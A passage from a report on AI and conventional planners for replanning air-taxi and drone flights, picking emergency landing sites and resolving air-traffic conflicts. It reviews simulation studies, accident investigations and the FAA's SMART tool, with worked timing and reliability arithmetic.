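which holds for about 5.8 minutes. If the destination closes five minutes into the flight, the option to turn back lasts another 50 seconds. IPyHOPPER's usual two or three seconds would be fast enough, but its five-minute timeouts would not. With several disruptions, the local editor with Gemini needed more than 52 seconds in one case out of twenty, so it would sometimes miss the chance as well.

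The new plan must also start from where the aircraft will be when it receives the plan, not where it was when someone requested it. AIRS handles this by separating Current Time from Recovery Start, and an air-taxi planner could do the same. The periods would have to be much shorter, and the planner would have to predict position and battery charge for when the aircraft switches plans.

A travel planner can correctly report that no valid trip exists, and ALAS stops when a repair uses too many resources. In either case, an air taxi would need a fallback plan, as with *SafeOrchestrate*, and that plan should be ready before the search starts.

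Each itinerary case also involved only one trip. A storm can disrupt thirty air taxis at once, and if a separate planner handles each one, several may choose the same free pad. Airline solvers avoid these conflicts by planning for all the aircraft in a single problem. This is a good reason to keep a solver central to fleet replanning, regardless of which system reads the messages.

The success rates above therefore can't serve as estimates for air taxis. Keeping changes small is probably valuable for air taxis too, and may matter even more in the air, because other operators and controllers have planned around the accepted route. It is probably also better to have a language model interpret the disruption and a solver find the plan, which is consistent with the itinerary results and the airlines' experience with solvers.

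A more relevant test would use a flight simulator that doesn't pause while the model answers. Vertiports would close one after another, which would also show whether errors build up from one revision to the next. The researchers would count how many aircraft land with less than their battery reserve, and they should run a solver with fixed rules on the same flights for comparison.

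## How could a wrong or late replan endanger a flight?

A replan endangers a flight when it uses up something the flight needs to end safely, such as battery charge, distance from other aircraft or a free place to land. Many bad replans only waste time and money. For example, if a planner sends an air taxi to a vertiport on the wrong side of the city, the passenger misses a meeting and the operator pays for a long car ride.

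Too much caution can also endanger a flight. A planner that diverts every flight at the first doubtful storm report mostly causes delay, but it also fills landing pads that an aircraft in real trouble may need.

The evidence on these dangers comes from simulations, tests on pictures, and investigations of accidents to small drones.

### Outdated data

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* summarises the early results from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. Amazon's crews normally did rooftop scans for new obstacles twice a day. That morning they scanned at about 6:58 and found nothing. Between 7:30 and 8:00, workers put up a mobile crane about 1.25 miles from the delivery centre. It reached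 about 197 feet, and the drones' planned route was at about 200 feet. The first drone hit the boom at 9:49, and the second hit the crane while its operator was still assessing the first strike.

The route was safe according to the 6:58 data but dangerous an hour later. The next scan was due around midday, so the crane could have stood there unnoticed for four hours. The second collision is more relevant to replanning, because the first had already shown that the route was blocked, yet the second drone's route didn't change in time.

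Regular updates and the aircraft's own sensors would normally catch outdated data. In Tolleson, updates were too infrequent and nothing on board prevented either collision. Weather data goes out of date much faster than a survey of obstacles. If a storm moves at 40 km/h, fifteen-minute-old data shows it 10 km from its current position. The software around the planner should record the age of each item and reject plans that rely on expired data.

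A replanned route that passes a geofence check is safe only if the geofence, the virtual boundary that the aircraft must not cross, is up to date and in the right place. At a holiday drone show in Orlando in 2024, a drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the NTSB found that the show's flight area was 59 feet out of place, which brought the drones closer to the spectators. The pilot had also failed to update the geofence. These were human errors in the set-up, and no automated planner chose the route.

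### A promise to another aircraft

Suppose two air taxis are due to cross the same point at the same height, one at 16:05 and the other at 16:08. At 16:00 a storm forces both to replan. Each planner checks its new route against the other aircraft's old route and finds no conflict. But the two new routes cross at another point, and both aircraft reach it at 16:07.

A shared deconfliction service can prevent this by accepting one plan at a time and comparing each with the latest plans it has accepted. It fails if an aircraft starts on its new route before the service accepts it, or if two services exchange updates too slowly. A controller or a collision-avoidance system then has to restore separation.

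Some broken commitments are more dangerous than others. An air taxi that misses its slot at a charger may only delay the next aircraft, but one that leaves its agreed altitude could endanger others within seconds. A planner should therefore distinguish the commitments it may break to save time from those it needs permission to change.

### Six air taxis and two pads

Suppose six air taxis, each with its own planner, divert to the same vertiport with two pads and arrive together. Each has 30% of its charge left, made up of a 25% reserve and 5% for the landing itself. Circling uses 3% a minute, and each landing occupies a pad for five minutes. (All these figures are assumptions.)

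The first two air taxis land with their reserves intact. The next two wait five minutes and land with 10% of their charge left. The last two would have to wait ten minutes, but their batteries would be empty by then. Each of the six plans would have been safe if the other five aircraft had gone elsewhere.

Pad reservations normally prevent this, because the vertiport turns the third aircraft away while it can still go somewhere else. They fail if all six planners are shown the same two free pads and send their aircraft before any of them has a confirmed reservation. An air taxi that lands with 10% battery may also have to recharge before it can leave, and it will then block the pad for much longer than five minutes unless a crew can tow it away. Language models may make the crowding worse, because planners that all run on the same model and receive the same closure message will probably tend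 to choose the same alternate.

A fleet planner can spread the aircraft over several vertiports. Some passengers then travel farther than necessary, but an operator should be willing to accept the extra time and expense.

### An alternate out of reach

Dispatchers name an alternate before take-off, and software can check that the aircraft has enough charge to reach it. This barrier fails if the check leaves out a factor, as FRAMe's check left out energy, or if nobody repeats the check during the flight.

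Suppose an air taxi's destination closes while it is on the way. The figures below are again assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- The battery is at 45%. Flying uses 3% a minute, landing uses 5%, and at least 25% must remain afterwards. The air taxi can therefore fly for another five minutes.
- It flies at 240 km/h, or 4 km a minute.
- The closed vertiport is 12 km ahead.
- One alternate, River, is 16 km behind.
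- The other, Hill, is 6 km ahead and 8 km to the right, so it is 10 km away in a straight line.

If the air taxi keeps flying towards the closed vertiport for $t$ minutes before it turns, it can reach River with its reserve intact as long as

$$t + \frac{16 + 4t}{4} \le 5,$$

which gives $t \le 0.5$, or 30 seconds. River disappears quickly because each second of flying away from it also adds a second to the way back. The condition for Hill is

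$$t + \frac{\sqrt{(6-4t)^2 + 8^2}}{4} \le 5,$$

which holds for about 161 seconds.

These limits assume still air. With a 40 km/h headwind on the way back to River, the 30 seconds shrink to 5. A planner with an old wind forecast would still count River as reachable after 20 seconds, when it was already too late. The energy reserve would normally absorb this error, but it may not be enough if the air taxi also has to wait for a pad.

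### An answer that arrives too late

Some language models would use much more of this time than others. In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured average response times from 3.8 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 25.8 seconds for GPT-5. The models were judging pictures of landing sites, so answers about routes could take more or less time, and newer models may be faster.

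Human approval also takes time. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) cites a European report which found that a startled pilot's decision-making can suffer for up to ten seconds. The table is based on the assumption that an operator needs those ten seconds and another twenty to read the plan. A busy operator first spends 30 seconds on each of two other aircraft.

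| What happens before the air taxi turns | Time | River (limit 30 s) | Hill (limit 161 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model, no approval | 4 s | Reachable | Reachable |
| Slow model, no approval | 26 s | Reachable, with 4 s to spare | Reachable |
| Fast model, operator approves | 34 s | Too late | Reachable |
| Slow model, operator approves | 56 s | Too late | Reachable |
| Slow model fails the first check and answers again, busy operator approves | 142 s | Too late | Reachable, with 19 s to spare |
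| Five answers in a row from slow models, busy operator approves | 219 s | Too late | Too late |

In the third row, a plan to fly to River is correct when the model writes it but out of date by the time the operator approves it. The operator may have read it carefully and found no mistake. Each plan should therefore have an expiry time, after which the software withdraws it.

"Too late" means that the air taxi would land with less than its required reserve, though it wouldn't necessarily crash. In the last row, it reaches the closed vertiport after 180 seconds and circles there. It would then land with about 22% charge at Hill or 8% at River, where a three-minute wait for a pad would leave too little charge to land. Nearly empty batteries also deliver less power, and a vertical landing needs a lot of it.

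Circling while the planner works would extend the limit for River to 60 seconds but reduce the one for Hill to 150, because flying on at first brings the air taxi closer to Hill. The best response is probably to turn towards Hill immediately, under a fallback plan approved before take-off. The air taxi would land there with 32.5%, and the model and the operator could look for a better plan on the way.

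A time limit on the model's answer would normally trigger such a fallback. But a fixed limit of, say, one minute is too long for River and needlessly short for Hill. The software should calculate the limit from the options that remain and subtract the time it needs for checks and approval.

Running the model on the ground also adds delay and makes the drone depend on an unstable link, as Zhao and Lin (2025) point out in *General-Purpose Aerial Intelligent Agents Empowered by Large Language Models*. They therefore put a 14-billion-parameter model on board a prototype drone. It produced five to six tokens a second and drew about 220 watts. At that speed, a 150-token answer takes nearly half a minute. A model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning first would take about three minutes, and by then the air taxi could no longer reach either alternate with its reserve. In Zhao and Lin's design,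 a person reviews the mission plan before the flight, and faster conventional programs avoid obstacles during it.

### Choosing an emergency landing site from pictures

If no vertiport is within reach, the aircraft has to land somewhere else. Conventional sensors can find flat ground, but it may be a motorway or a playground full of children. Researchers have therefore tried language models that can also read images.

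*Semantically Aware UAV Landing Site Assessment from Remote Sensing Imagery* (Hua, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for assessing landing sites. An image-recognition program first labels the terrain in aerial or satellite pictures and discards unsuitable areas. A language model then inspects each remaining site for hazards such as vehicles or rubble. Finally, a language model ranks the sites using the time of day, the weather and map data on nearby schools, petrol stations and power lines. For example, a school playground might be acceptable at midnight but not at ten on a weekday morning.

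The filter saved a lot of work, since GPT-4.1 accepted 57% of the filtered sites in pictures of Potsdam, compared with 19% of random ones. But according to the researchers' labels, 14% of the sites it accepted in the Potsdam pictures were unsuitable, as were 21% of those it accepted in lower-resolution pictures of Nanjing.

In the ranking test, each problem had four candidate sites. The system identified both the best and the worst in 68% of cases for Potsdam and 67% for Nanjing. It made critical errors in 11% and 8% of cases, respectively, and reached no confident decision in the rest. When it had only the pictures and no map data, critical errors rose to 28% and 27%.

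Hua and colleagues add that the error rate falls to 5% if they exclude 80 edge cases involving things such as opening hours. An aircraft in trouble may face hard cases like these, so 8% and 11% are the more useful figures. A satellite picture may also be months old, and it can't show whether a crowd is standing on the site today.

The researchers treat delay as part of the safety problem but don't give response times in seconds. They suggest preparing a map of landing risks for the whole region in advance, so the aircraft only has to look up the nearest good site.

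### Sudden landings in a simulated city

Ortiz and colleagues used the drone's own camera, which shows the site as it is now. Conventional software finds flat surfaces and sends up to five pictures to the model, which ranks them. The drone flies to the top-ranked site, and the model uses a close-up to confirm or reject it. If the model rejects the site, another round begins. If it confirms the site, a conventional controller handles the last few metres.

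With GPT-5, the simulated drone landed safely from 15 of 20 starting points across the city, all 15 times on an open rooftop. With only 20 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 90%. In two of the five failures, the drone landed on a roof cluttered with ventilation equipment, and in two others it landed on a highway. In the fifth, the model rejected one site after another until the drone reached its limit of ten rounds and had to land. In the last round, the model mistook pipes on a clear roof for birds.

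The confirmation step was valuable. In one run, a highway was empty when the model chose it, but a car had arrived by the time the drone was overhead, so the model called off the landing. The same thing happened three rounds later. The drone finally landed on that highway in the fifth round, during a gap in the traffic. The confirmation step could detect a car already there, but it couldn't guarantee that none would arrive during the descent. The instructions also required the model to pick a site even if none was safe, which may have encouraged it to keep choosing the highway.

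Ortiz and colleagues consider response times under 30 seconds reasonable. But each round needs two answers, and safe landings took 2.2 rounds on average. If every answer took 25.8 seconds, GPT-5's average, the total wait for the model would be nearly two minutes in a typical safe landing. It would be more than eight and a half minutes in the ten-round failure, and a Wing delivery drone can fly for only about twelve minutes.

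Smaller models were not a simple solution. GPT-5-nano was slightly slower than GPT-5-mini and much less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the fastest and landed safely in at least 80% of runs in two prepared scenarios, but the researchers didn't try it in the city-wide test. Mistral's model answered in about seven seconds, but in simulated rain it landed safely in at most half the runs.

### An emergency planner without a language model

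Tekaslan and Atkins designed a conventional planner for a Cessna 182, a light aircraft, whose engine fails near Washington, D.C. The planner chooses among known airports and searches for a gliding path that avoids busy air corridors and, in one version, densely populated areas. The aircraft can't climb again or wait, so a late plan is even more dangerous than for an air taxi with some charge left.

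In 1,000 simulated emergencies, the search took 2.9 seconds on average when it considered only air traffic and succeeded with the best landing site. Also considering the risk to people on the ground raised the average to about nine seconds. When the planner could also try other sites, the average was nearly 30 seconds, about as long as one answer from GPT-5. The slowest search took more than six minutes.

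Tekaslan and Atkins deal with this by adding a simpler planner that joins straight lines and turns and needs well under a second. The aircraft would have a simple plan almost at once and could switch to a better one if the search found one in time. In the tests that considered only air traffic, at least one of the two planners found a path in every case. They set a limit of three seconds, roughly the time needed to steady the aircraft after the engine fails. Where the two paths differed appreciably in risk, the search found a path with less exposure to air traffic within that limit in 62% of cases. In the other 38%, it was too slow or its path was worse.

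| | Hua and colleagues | Ortiz and colleagues | Tekaslan and Atkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which unprepared site is safest | Where a drone can land now | How to glide to a known airport |
| Test | Labelled aerial and satellite pictures | 20 starts in a simulated city | 1,000 simulated engine failures |
| Result | Best and worst sites correct in 67–68% of cases | 75% safe landings | A path in every case, with the simple planner as backup |
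| Response time | Not given | 3.8–25.8 s per answer | 2.9 s to nearly 30 s on average |

The success rates aren't comparable. Tekaslan and Atkins included only emergencies in which the aircraft could reach at least one airport, and they assumed a known, steady wind. Their planner uses past traffic to avoid places where aircraft usually fly, but it doesn't track where aircraft are at that moment. It also can't check whether a roof is clear, the task Ortiz and colleagues give to the language model.

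The two approaches could work together. Conventional software would first list the places the aircraft can still reach, and a vision model would then assess only those, so it could not recommend an otherwise suitable landing site that is too far away.

### Automated landings in accident reports

Amazon's delivery drones already make emergency landings without a language model, as far as the available descriptions show. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, if a drone meets unexpected weather, an obstacle or other air traffic, it switches to vertical flight and uses its sensors to look for a clear spot. Amazon calls this a safe contingent landing.

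An Amazon drone crashed in Pendleton, Oregon, in February 2025 while the company was testing this function. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), Amazon had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the test drone while it hovered there. The test drone then hit the ground or an object and was substantially damaged, but nobody was hurt. Of the accidents described here, this one is the most clearly connected to automated replanning. Because the test was deliberately difficult, it is weak evidence of how often the function fails in service.

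The cause of the November 2026 accident in Michigan is still undetermined. An Amazon delivery drone hit power lines and a garage in a Detroit suburb (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*), and the FAA and the NTSB are investigating (Aviation Week, 2026, *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*). Until they publish their findings, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the drone was following its original route or had changed it.

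## Can language models keep aircraft apart and judge a flight's path?

A new route around a storm may cross the paths of aircraft that were nowhere near the old one. If a diversion puts two air taxis head-on, 12 km apart and each flying at 240 km/h, they will meet in 90 seconds. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) points out that a controller program that doesn't look far enough ahead may resolve one such conflict but create a more severe one downstream.

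Someone therefore has to predict where the aircraft will be, choose a change of heading, height or speed, and pass on the instruction. Researchers have tested language models on all of these tasks, using recorded flights and simulators. No model directed a real aircraft in any of the tests below.

### Nine models in the controller's role

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models act as the controller for one real flight, a Cessna's tour of San Francisco Bay with 36 exchanges between pilot and controllers. Each model received the pilot's messages one at a time and wrote the replies. The researchers used five prompts, from a few lines about the role to a long script of prescribed answers. They tested each prompt with and without the transcript of another flight as an example, and with either the model's own earlier replies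 or the real controllers' replies in the conversation history. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 540 conversations.

The researchers compared each reply with the real one using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1. It is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

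$$\frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

The best average score was 0.31, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 when given the example flight and the real controller's earlier replies. That is low, but a low score doesn't prove that an instruction was wrong, because there are often several correct ways to answer a pilot.

A higher score doesn't prove that a reply was right, either. Near the end of the flight, the pilot, still in the air, announced a full-stop landing. Gemma 2 9B told the aircraft to taxi to the run-up area, where pilots test the engine before take-off. That reply scored 0.39 because the aircraft's four-word callsign and the words "to" and "the" also occur in the real reply. GPT-5.4-mini cleared the aircraft to land, which a human expert rated fully correct, but its reply scores only 0.34 by the same formula.

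GPT-5.5 also rated 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5. The models averaged about 4.1 for callsign use and for brevity, but only 2.1 for correctness. GPT-5.4 scored highest on correctness, with 2.86. These ratings overstate the models' performance because the researchers had selected the 25 replies closest to the real ones for each combination of model and set-up.

On 180 replies that both rated, the human expert gave a higher average score for correctness (3.79) than GPT-5.5 did (2.89). But the expert could see GPT-5.5's ratings, and gave full marks to one reply that invented an aircraft approaching a runway. It is therefore unclear how often the models were right, although both raters scored correctness lower than any other criterion.

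Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current models often sound like controllers without making correct decisions, and that they should stay outside the control loop. They think models could still draft routine messages, support training simulators or screen recordings. Their caution seems right, especially because listeners have little reason to check a fluent answer.

However, the test provides limited evidence about separation. At one point, the real controller told the pilot to turn 15 degrees left to pass behind an aircraft two miles ahead. The models had no radar picture. Their only possible information about that aircraft was the real controller's earlier warning, if the prompt included it, and even then they lacked its current position. A human controller without radar would also have done badly. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say that better prompts can't replace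 live data on traffic and weather.

### How early errors build up

A model's earlier replies become part of the text it continues, so if it has answered "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, it is more likely to answer "Roger" again.

With the most scripted prompt and the example flight, replacing the models' own earlier replies with the real controller's raised the average ROUGE-L score from 0.159 to 0.224, and all nine models improved. With the lightest prompt, the score was 0.244 either way. Averaged over all five prompts, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The real replies therefore helped mainly where the models had scored poorly without them.

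The script was partly at fault. In the researchers' example, a model answers "Roger" three times in a row and fails to send the pilot on to the Hayward control tower. The most scripted prompt, which appears to be the one used here, gives "Roger." as the reply to the pilot's message at that point and to the two messages before it, so the model was following its instructions. The prompt also gives "Roger." where the real controller told the pilot to turn behind the other aircraft. When the prompt included the real controller's replies, the model departed from the script and handed the pilot over correctly.

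The pilot's side of the conversation was fixed, so the pilot kept acknowledging instructions the model had never given. A real pilot would have asked what was going on, which might have corrected some errors early. Other errors might have led to a wrong turn.

Repeated replanning could have the same problem. If the prompt still contains a route the operator rejected, but not the rejection, the next plan may start from a route the aircraft never flew. An external record like the one in ALAS would help prevent this.

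The real controller's messages included wind and air-pressure figures, and after seeing them, the models gave such figures more often but made up the values. Their rating for avoiding invented details fell from 2.9 to 2.4. A planner therefore needs current data as well as an accurate message history.

### Choosing a manoeuvre

Other researchers left out most of the conversation and had language models choose the manoeuvre. Xue and colleagues, who also built the command translator at NASA, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to steer one aircraft past five others. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) did something similar for delivery drones. Both teams fine-tuned their models, meaning they trained an existing model further for one task. *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (Andriuškevičius and Sun, Delft University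 of Technology, 2024) had already tested general-purpose models without such training.

All three teams used the BlueSky simulator, but their tests were quite different.

| | Xue and colleagues | Sharifi and colleagues | Andriuškevičius and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Qwen-Math-7B, fine-tuned | GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B |
| Traffic | One aircraft and five intruders | 25–30 drones, ten of them controlled by the model | Two to four aircraft that would collide without intervention |
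| Possible actions | Turn left or right by 22.5° or 45°, or keep the heading | Accelerate, hold speed or decelerate | Simulator commands, mainly for altitude and heading |
| Data supplied | Positions and speeds, after a separate program has detected a conflict | A description of nearby drones | Positions and predicted conflicts, on request |
| Number of runs | 1,000 | 10 in each of three scenarios | 120 for each set-up |
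| Meaning of success | The aircraft reaches its waypoint without a collision | A model-controlled drone finishes without a near mid-air collision | The conflict ends without a loss of separation |
| Success before fine-tuning | 65.9% | 5–20% | – |
| Success in the test | 94.8% | 52–77% | 52–99% |

The detailed results show that a conventional neural network, which the researchers trained for comparison, achieved the top success rate of 96.1% given in NASA's summary. Fine-tuned GPT-2 reached 94.8%. The difference could be due to chance, but GPT-2 also made more unnecessary turns. The conventional network had about 12,000 adjustable values, while the researchers adjusted more than seven million in GPT-2.

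Before training, GPT-2 did about as well as choosing turns at random, which succeeded in 64.3% of runs. Many of the situations were therefore easy, and the improvement came from the remaining third. In training, the researchers rewarded the model for staying clear of other aircraft and penalised detours and sharp turns. GPT-2 learned to avoid collisions, but there was little reason to use a language model, because the input was mostly distances, speeds and the sines and cosines of angles, and the output was one of five numbers, without an explanation.

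Sharifi and colleagues wrote a set of rules for when a drone should speed up or slow down, and used them to label about 38,000 simulated situations. After training on these examples, the model chose the same action as the rules in 88% of new cases, up from 27% before training. This figure measures only how well the model reproduces the rules, which need no language model and take hardly any time to run. The researchers leave a comparison with established rule-based methods to future work, so it is unclear whether the model offers any advantage over the rules it learned from.

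General-purpose models are more attractive in this respect because they can use plain-language preferences and explain a manoeuvre. In the Delft test, the model could query the simulator for conflicts, issue a command and check the result. GPT-4o resolved 112 of 120 conflicts without a library of past solutions and 119 with it. Llama 3 70B resolved 62 without the library and 91 with it. The library contained 110 records "out of a possible 120", so they apparently came from the same conflicts used in the test. As with FRAMe's memory, the improvement is therefore a poor guide to performance in unfamiliar situations.

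### When one manoeuvre causes the next conflict

The drone model agreed with the rules 88% of the time, but its rate of safe flights was not as high. In the full simulation, there were still between 1.0 and 1.9 near mid-air collisions per run, compared with 3.4 to 4.0 before training. Each action changes the next situation for every drone nearby, so a few wrong decisions at a busy crossing can undo many correct ones. The model also found only 66% of the correct actions (its recall), which suggests that the 88% average hides worse performance on the less common ones.

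Mixed traffic was also difficult. Sharifi and colleagues trained another version of the model with rewards. In one scenario, it had the fewest near-collisions when both drones used the model, at 0.6 per run. But it had 1.7 per run with drones that followed the rules, compared with 1.1 for the version trained on examples. An operator's drones may therefore cooperate well with one another but still endanger a competitor's.

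In some tests, the Delft researchers divided the work among a planner, an executor that sent the commands, and a verifier that checked for remaining conflicts. In one case, the planner assigned an aircraft a 4,000-foot altitude change. The verifier acted before the change had taken effect and directed two aircraft to climb towards each other. In other cases, the agents copied a stored solution that didn't fit the situation and created new conflicts.

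Llama 3 also generated the false statement that a vertical gap of 500 feet was more than the required 2,000. A conventional program could catch this error with a single comparison. It could also simulate each proposed manoeuvre several minutes ahead before any aircraft carried it out, which might have prevented the two climbs.

Andriuškevičius and Sun revised their prompts and reran only the conflicts that had failed, so they can't tell whether the new prompts would cause failures in conflicts the models had already solved. Most of the reruns ended safely. But for Llama 3 with several agents and no library, four of the five reruns ended in collisions, compared with two collisions and three losses of separation in the original runs.

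Speed need not be the main obstacle. In the controller test, the models typically answered in 0.26 to 1.74 seconds, although the replies were only a sentence or two. The drone model needed about 0.2 seconds for each drone, so one computer serving ten drones in turn would take about two seconds, in which the faster type of drone can fly 90 metres. Slow hardware is a much bigger problem, since one four-aircraft conflict would have taken more than ten minutes on the Delft university cluster.

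### Predicting where an aircraft will be

Before choosing a manoeuvre, a controller needs to know which aircraft will get too close. Small errors matter, because if a planner has an air taxi's heading wrong by five degrees, the aircraft's predicted position will be off by about a kilometre after three minutes at 240 km/h.

*PilotBench* compared language models with conventional forecasting programs at predicting an aircraft's next position and attitude. The data came from 708 segments of real flights by two types of light aircraft around an airport. A specialised forecaster had an average error of 7.01. Among the leading language models, Qwen3-32B had the lowest error, at 9.54, and most of the next-best models had errors between 11 and 14. In climb and approach, the language models' errors rose above 13, while the specialised forecaster's stayed below 8.

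The researchers don't give a unit for these errors, which presumably combine quantities as different as position and bank angle, so nobody can convert them into metres or compare them with a separation minimum. An error in one predicted step would also carry over into a forecast several minutes long.

*PilotBench* includes safety limits on what an aircraft can physically do. Prompting models to reason about flight physics first reduced violations by about a quarter, and Qwen3-32B broke the limits in fewer than 0.8% of cases. However, a path within these limits can still lead to a collision with another aircraft.

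The overall score is harder to interpret. It combines accuracy $R$ with instruction-following $I$:

$$0.6\,R + 0.4\,I.$$

The researchers link scores of 50 or more to official standards for navigation accuracy. The model QVQ-72B-Preview scored 63.85, which they match to a standard for navigating within two to four nautical miles, even though it gave its answer in the required format in only 2.7% of cases. No operator could use a planner whose output is unreadable 97% of the time, so the link to navigation standards shouldn't count as evidence of safety.

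### Why the results differ

The models' age and size explain little of their performance. GPT-2 avoided collisions in 94.8% of runs, while the much newer GPT-5.4 scored below 3 out of 5 for correctness as a controller.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 1.75 out of 5 for correctness in the controller test. It did very well in *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026), where models had to tell dangerous situations, such as two aircraft on final approach to the same runway, from normal ones. On 94 invented scenarios, it scored 0.964 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. But it received information about the traffic and only had to choose between two answers, without deciding which aircraft should turn away or by how much.

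The information a model is given probably affects its performance most. In the Delft test, the simulator calculated how soon and how closely two aircraft would pass, and GPT-4o did well even without fine-tuning. At NASA, a separate program detected the conflict, and the model had only five possible actions. These models did better partly because conventional software handled much of the task. That is a sensible design, but the success rates measure the whole system rather than the model alone. A model that also has to find the conflicts might do much worse.

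Fine-tuning clearly helped the small models, but only on the narrow task in their training. NASA's version of GPT-2 can't generate instructions to climb. The drone model can only generate instructions to slow down, so it can't resolve conflicts that require another manoeuvre, such as a turn.

The choice of measure can also affect how reliable a model appears. Suppose a controller says "Hold short of runway two eight left" and a model writes "right" instead of "left". Six of the seven words are correct, so the model scores 0.86 on ROUGE-L, but the aircraft may stop at the wrong runway. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that ordinary average scores substantially overstate how reliably models understand controllers' instructions. When the researchers weighted errors by their consequences and required every part of an instruction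 to be correct, all the models did markedly worse. The mistakes were concentrated in items such as runway names and limits on movement, even when the model had recognised the type of instruction. Under realistic voice conditions, the results were much worse still.

### How rare failures would have to be

None of the three manoeuvre studies sets a limit on how often separation may fail. To get a sense of scale, suppose a drone network makes 5,000 flights a day and one flight in a hundred needs a manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft. That makes 50 conflicts a day. (Both figures are assumptions.)

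| Failure rate | Source of the rate | Failures with 50 conflicts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 23–48% | Sharifi and colleagues, per model-controlled drone | 12–24 a day |
| 5.2% | Xue and colleagues, per run | 2–3 a day |
| 0.8% | Andriuškevičius and Sun, best set-up | One every two or three days |
| 0.0005% | An assumed goal | One in ten years |

The first three rates come from deliberately difficult traffic, so ordinary operations would probably go better. A failure may also not lead to a collision, because the aircraft may still miss each other or a separate collision-avoidance system may keep them apart. But even if real conflicts were a hundred times easier than those in the NASA test, a failure would still occur about every five or six weeks.

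The tests are also far too small to demonstrate the rate in the last row. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each conflict and the conflicts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, researchers need a run without failures of about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing that a system probably fails no more than once in ten years, or once in 182,500 conflicts, would take about 550,000 tests in a row without a failure. Even a perfect result in the 120 Delft conflicts would only have shown that the failure rate was probably below 2.5%.

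A simulator could run half a million conflicts with a small, fast model, but the result would depend on whether the simulated wind, sensor errors and pilots' reactions resemble the real ones. Human examiners, as in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), may notice dangerous habits that a success rate doesn't show, but they can observe only a small fraction as many conflicts. A conventional program with a fixed rule is therefore much easier to justify for the separation decision itself, because engineers can analyse the rule directly and don't have to rely entirely on counting failures.

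## What AI already helps to handle air-traffic disruptions, and how has it been received?

In September 2026, traffic managers in the United States began using an AI tool, the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), to plan around storms and congestion. SMART recommends routes and departure times hours or days ahead, before a controller has to keep particular aircraft apart. People decide whether to follow each recommendation. The evidence on SMART consists of official statements, letters from members of Congress and press reports. The FAA doesn't say in its public descriptions whether SMART contains a language model.

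### How a recommendation reaches a flight

In June 2026, the FAA hired Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a Boston start-up, under a twelve-year contract worth about $875 million. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the contract covers both new traffic-flow software for the FAA's command centre and SMART, which works within it.

SMART draws on about 200 data streams. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* lists flight paths, weather, airport capacity, controller staffing and air traffic control communications among them. The software predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and suggests changes.

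SMART's clearest use is in handling storms. The FAA usually closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through, according to an AP report citing a government fact sheet. SMART is supposed to forecast how the weather will develop so that traffic managers can use these gaps. The forecast has to be accurate because an airliner 600 km away, flying at 800 km/h, needs 45 minutes to reach a gap, which may have closed by then.

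A team at a single site near Washington studies the software's output and sends recommendations to the command centre, which relays them to control facilities across the country. FAA staff review every recommendation, and local facility leaders can accept or reject the software's scheduling suggestions, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford described another use to a House subcommittee on 1 December. He said the agency was working with airlines to validate SMART as a way to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. The dispatcher and the captain would still have to agree on the plan.

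Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart. Bedford said SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, the facilities that control aircraft between airports, so an error in SMART shouldn't corrupt a controller's radar display. But if people accept a bad recommendation, it could still send more aircraft through a block of airspace than its controllers can comfortably handle.

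### "Predictive AI" and "dumb AI"

The FAA's two-page fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, attributes the forecasts to "AI" without specifying the kind. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* calls it predictive AI. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. He had earlier said the tools his department was considering differ from the advanced general-purpose models that worry people, according to AVweb's *Duffy*.

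These descriptions don't name the AI models SMART uses, but they suggest forecasting models combined with some form of optimisation. They don't rule out a smaller role for a language model, perhaps interpreting the air traffic control communications among the inputs. House Democrats asked the FAA in October which AI models SMART uses.

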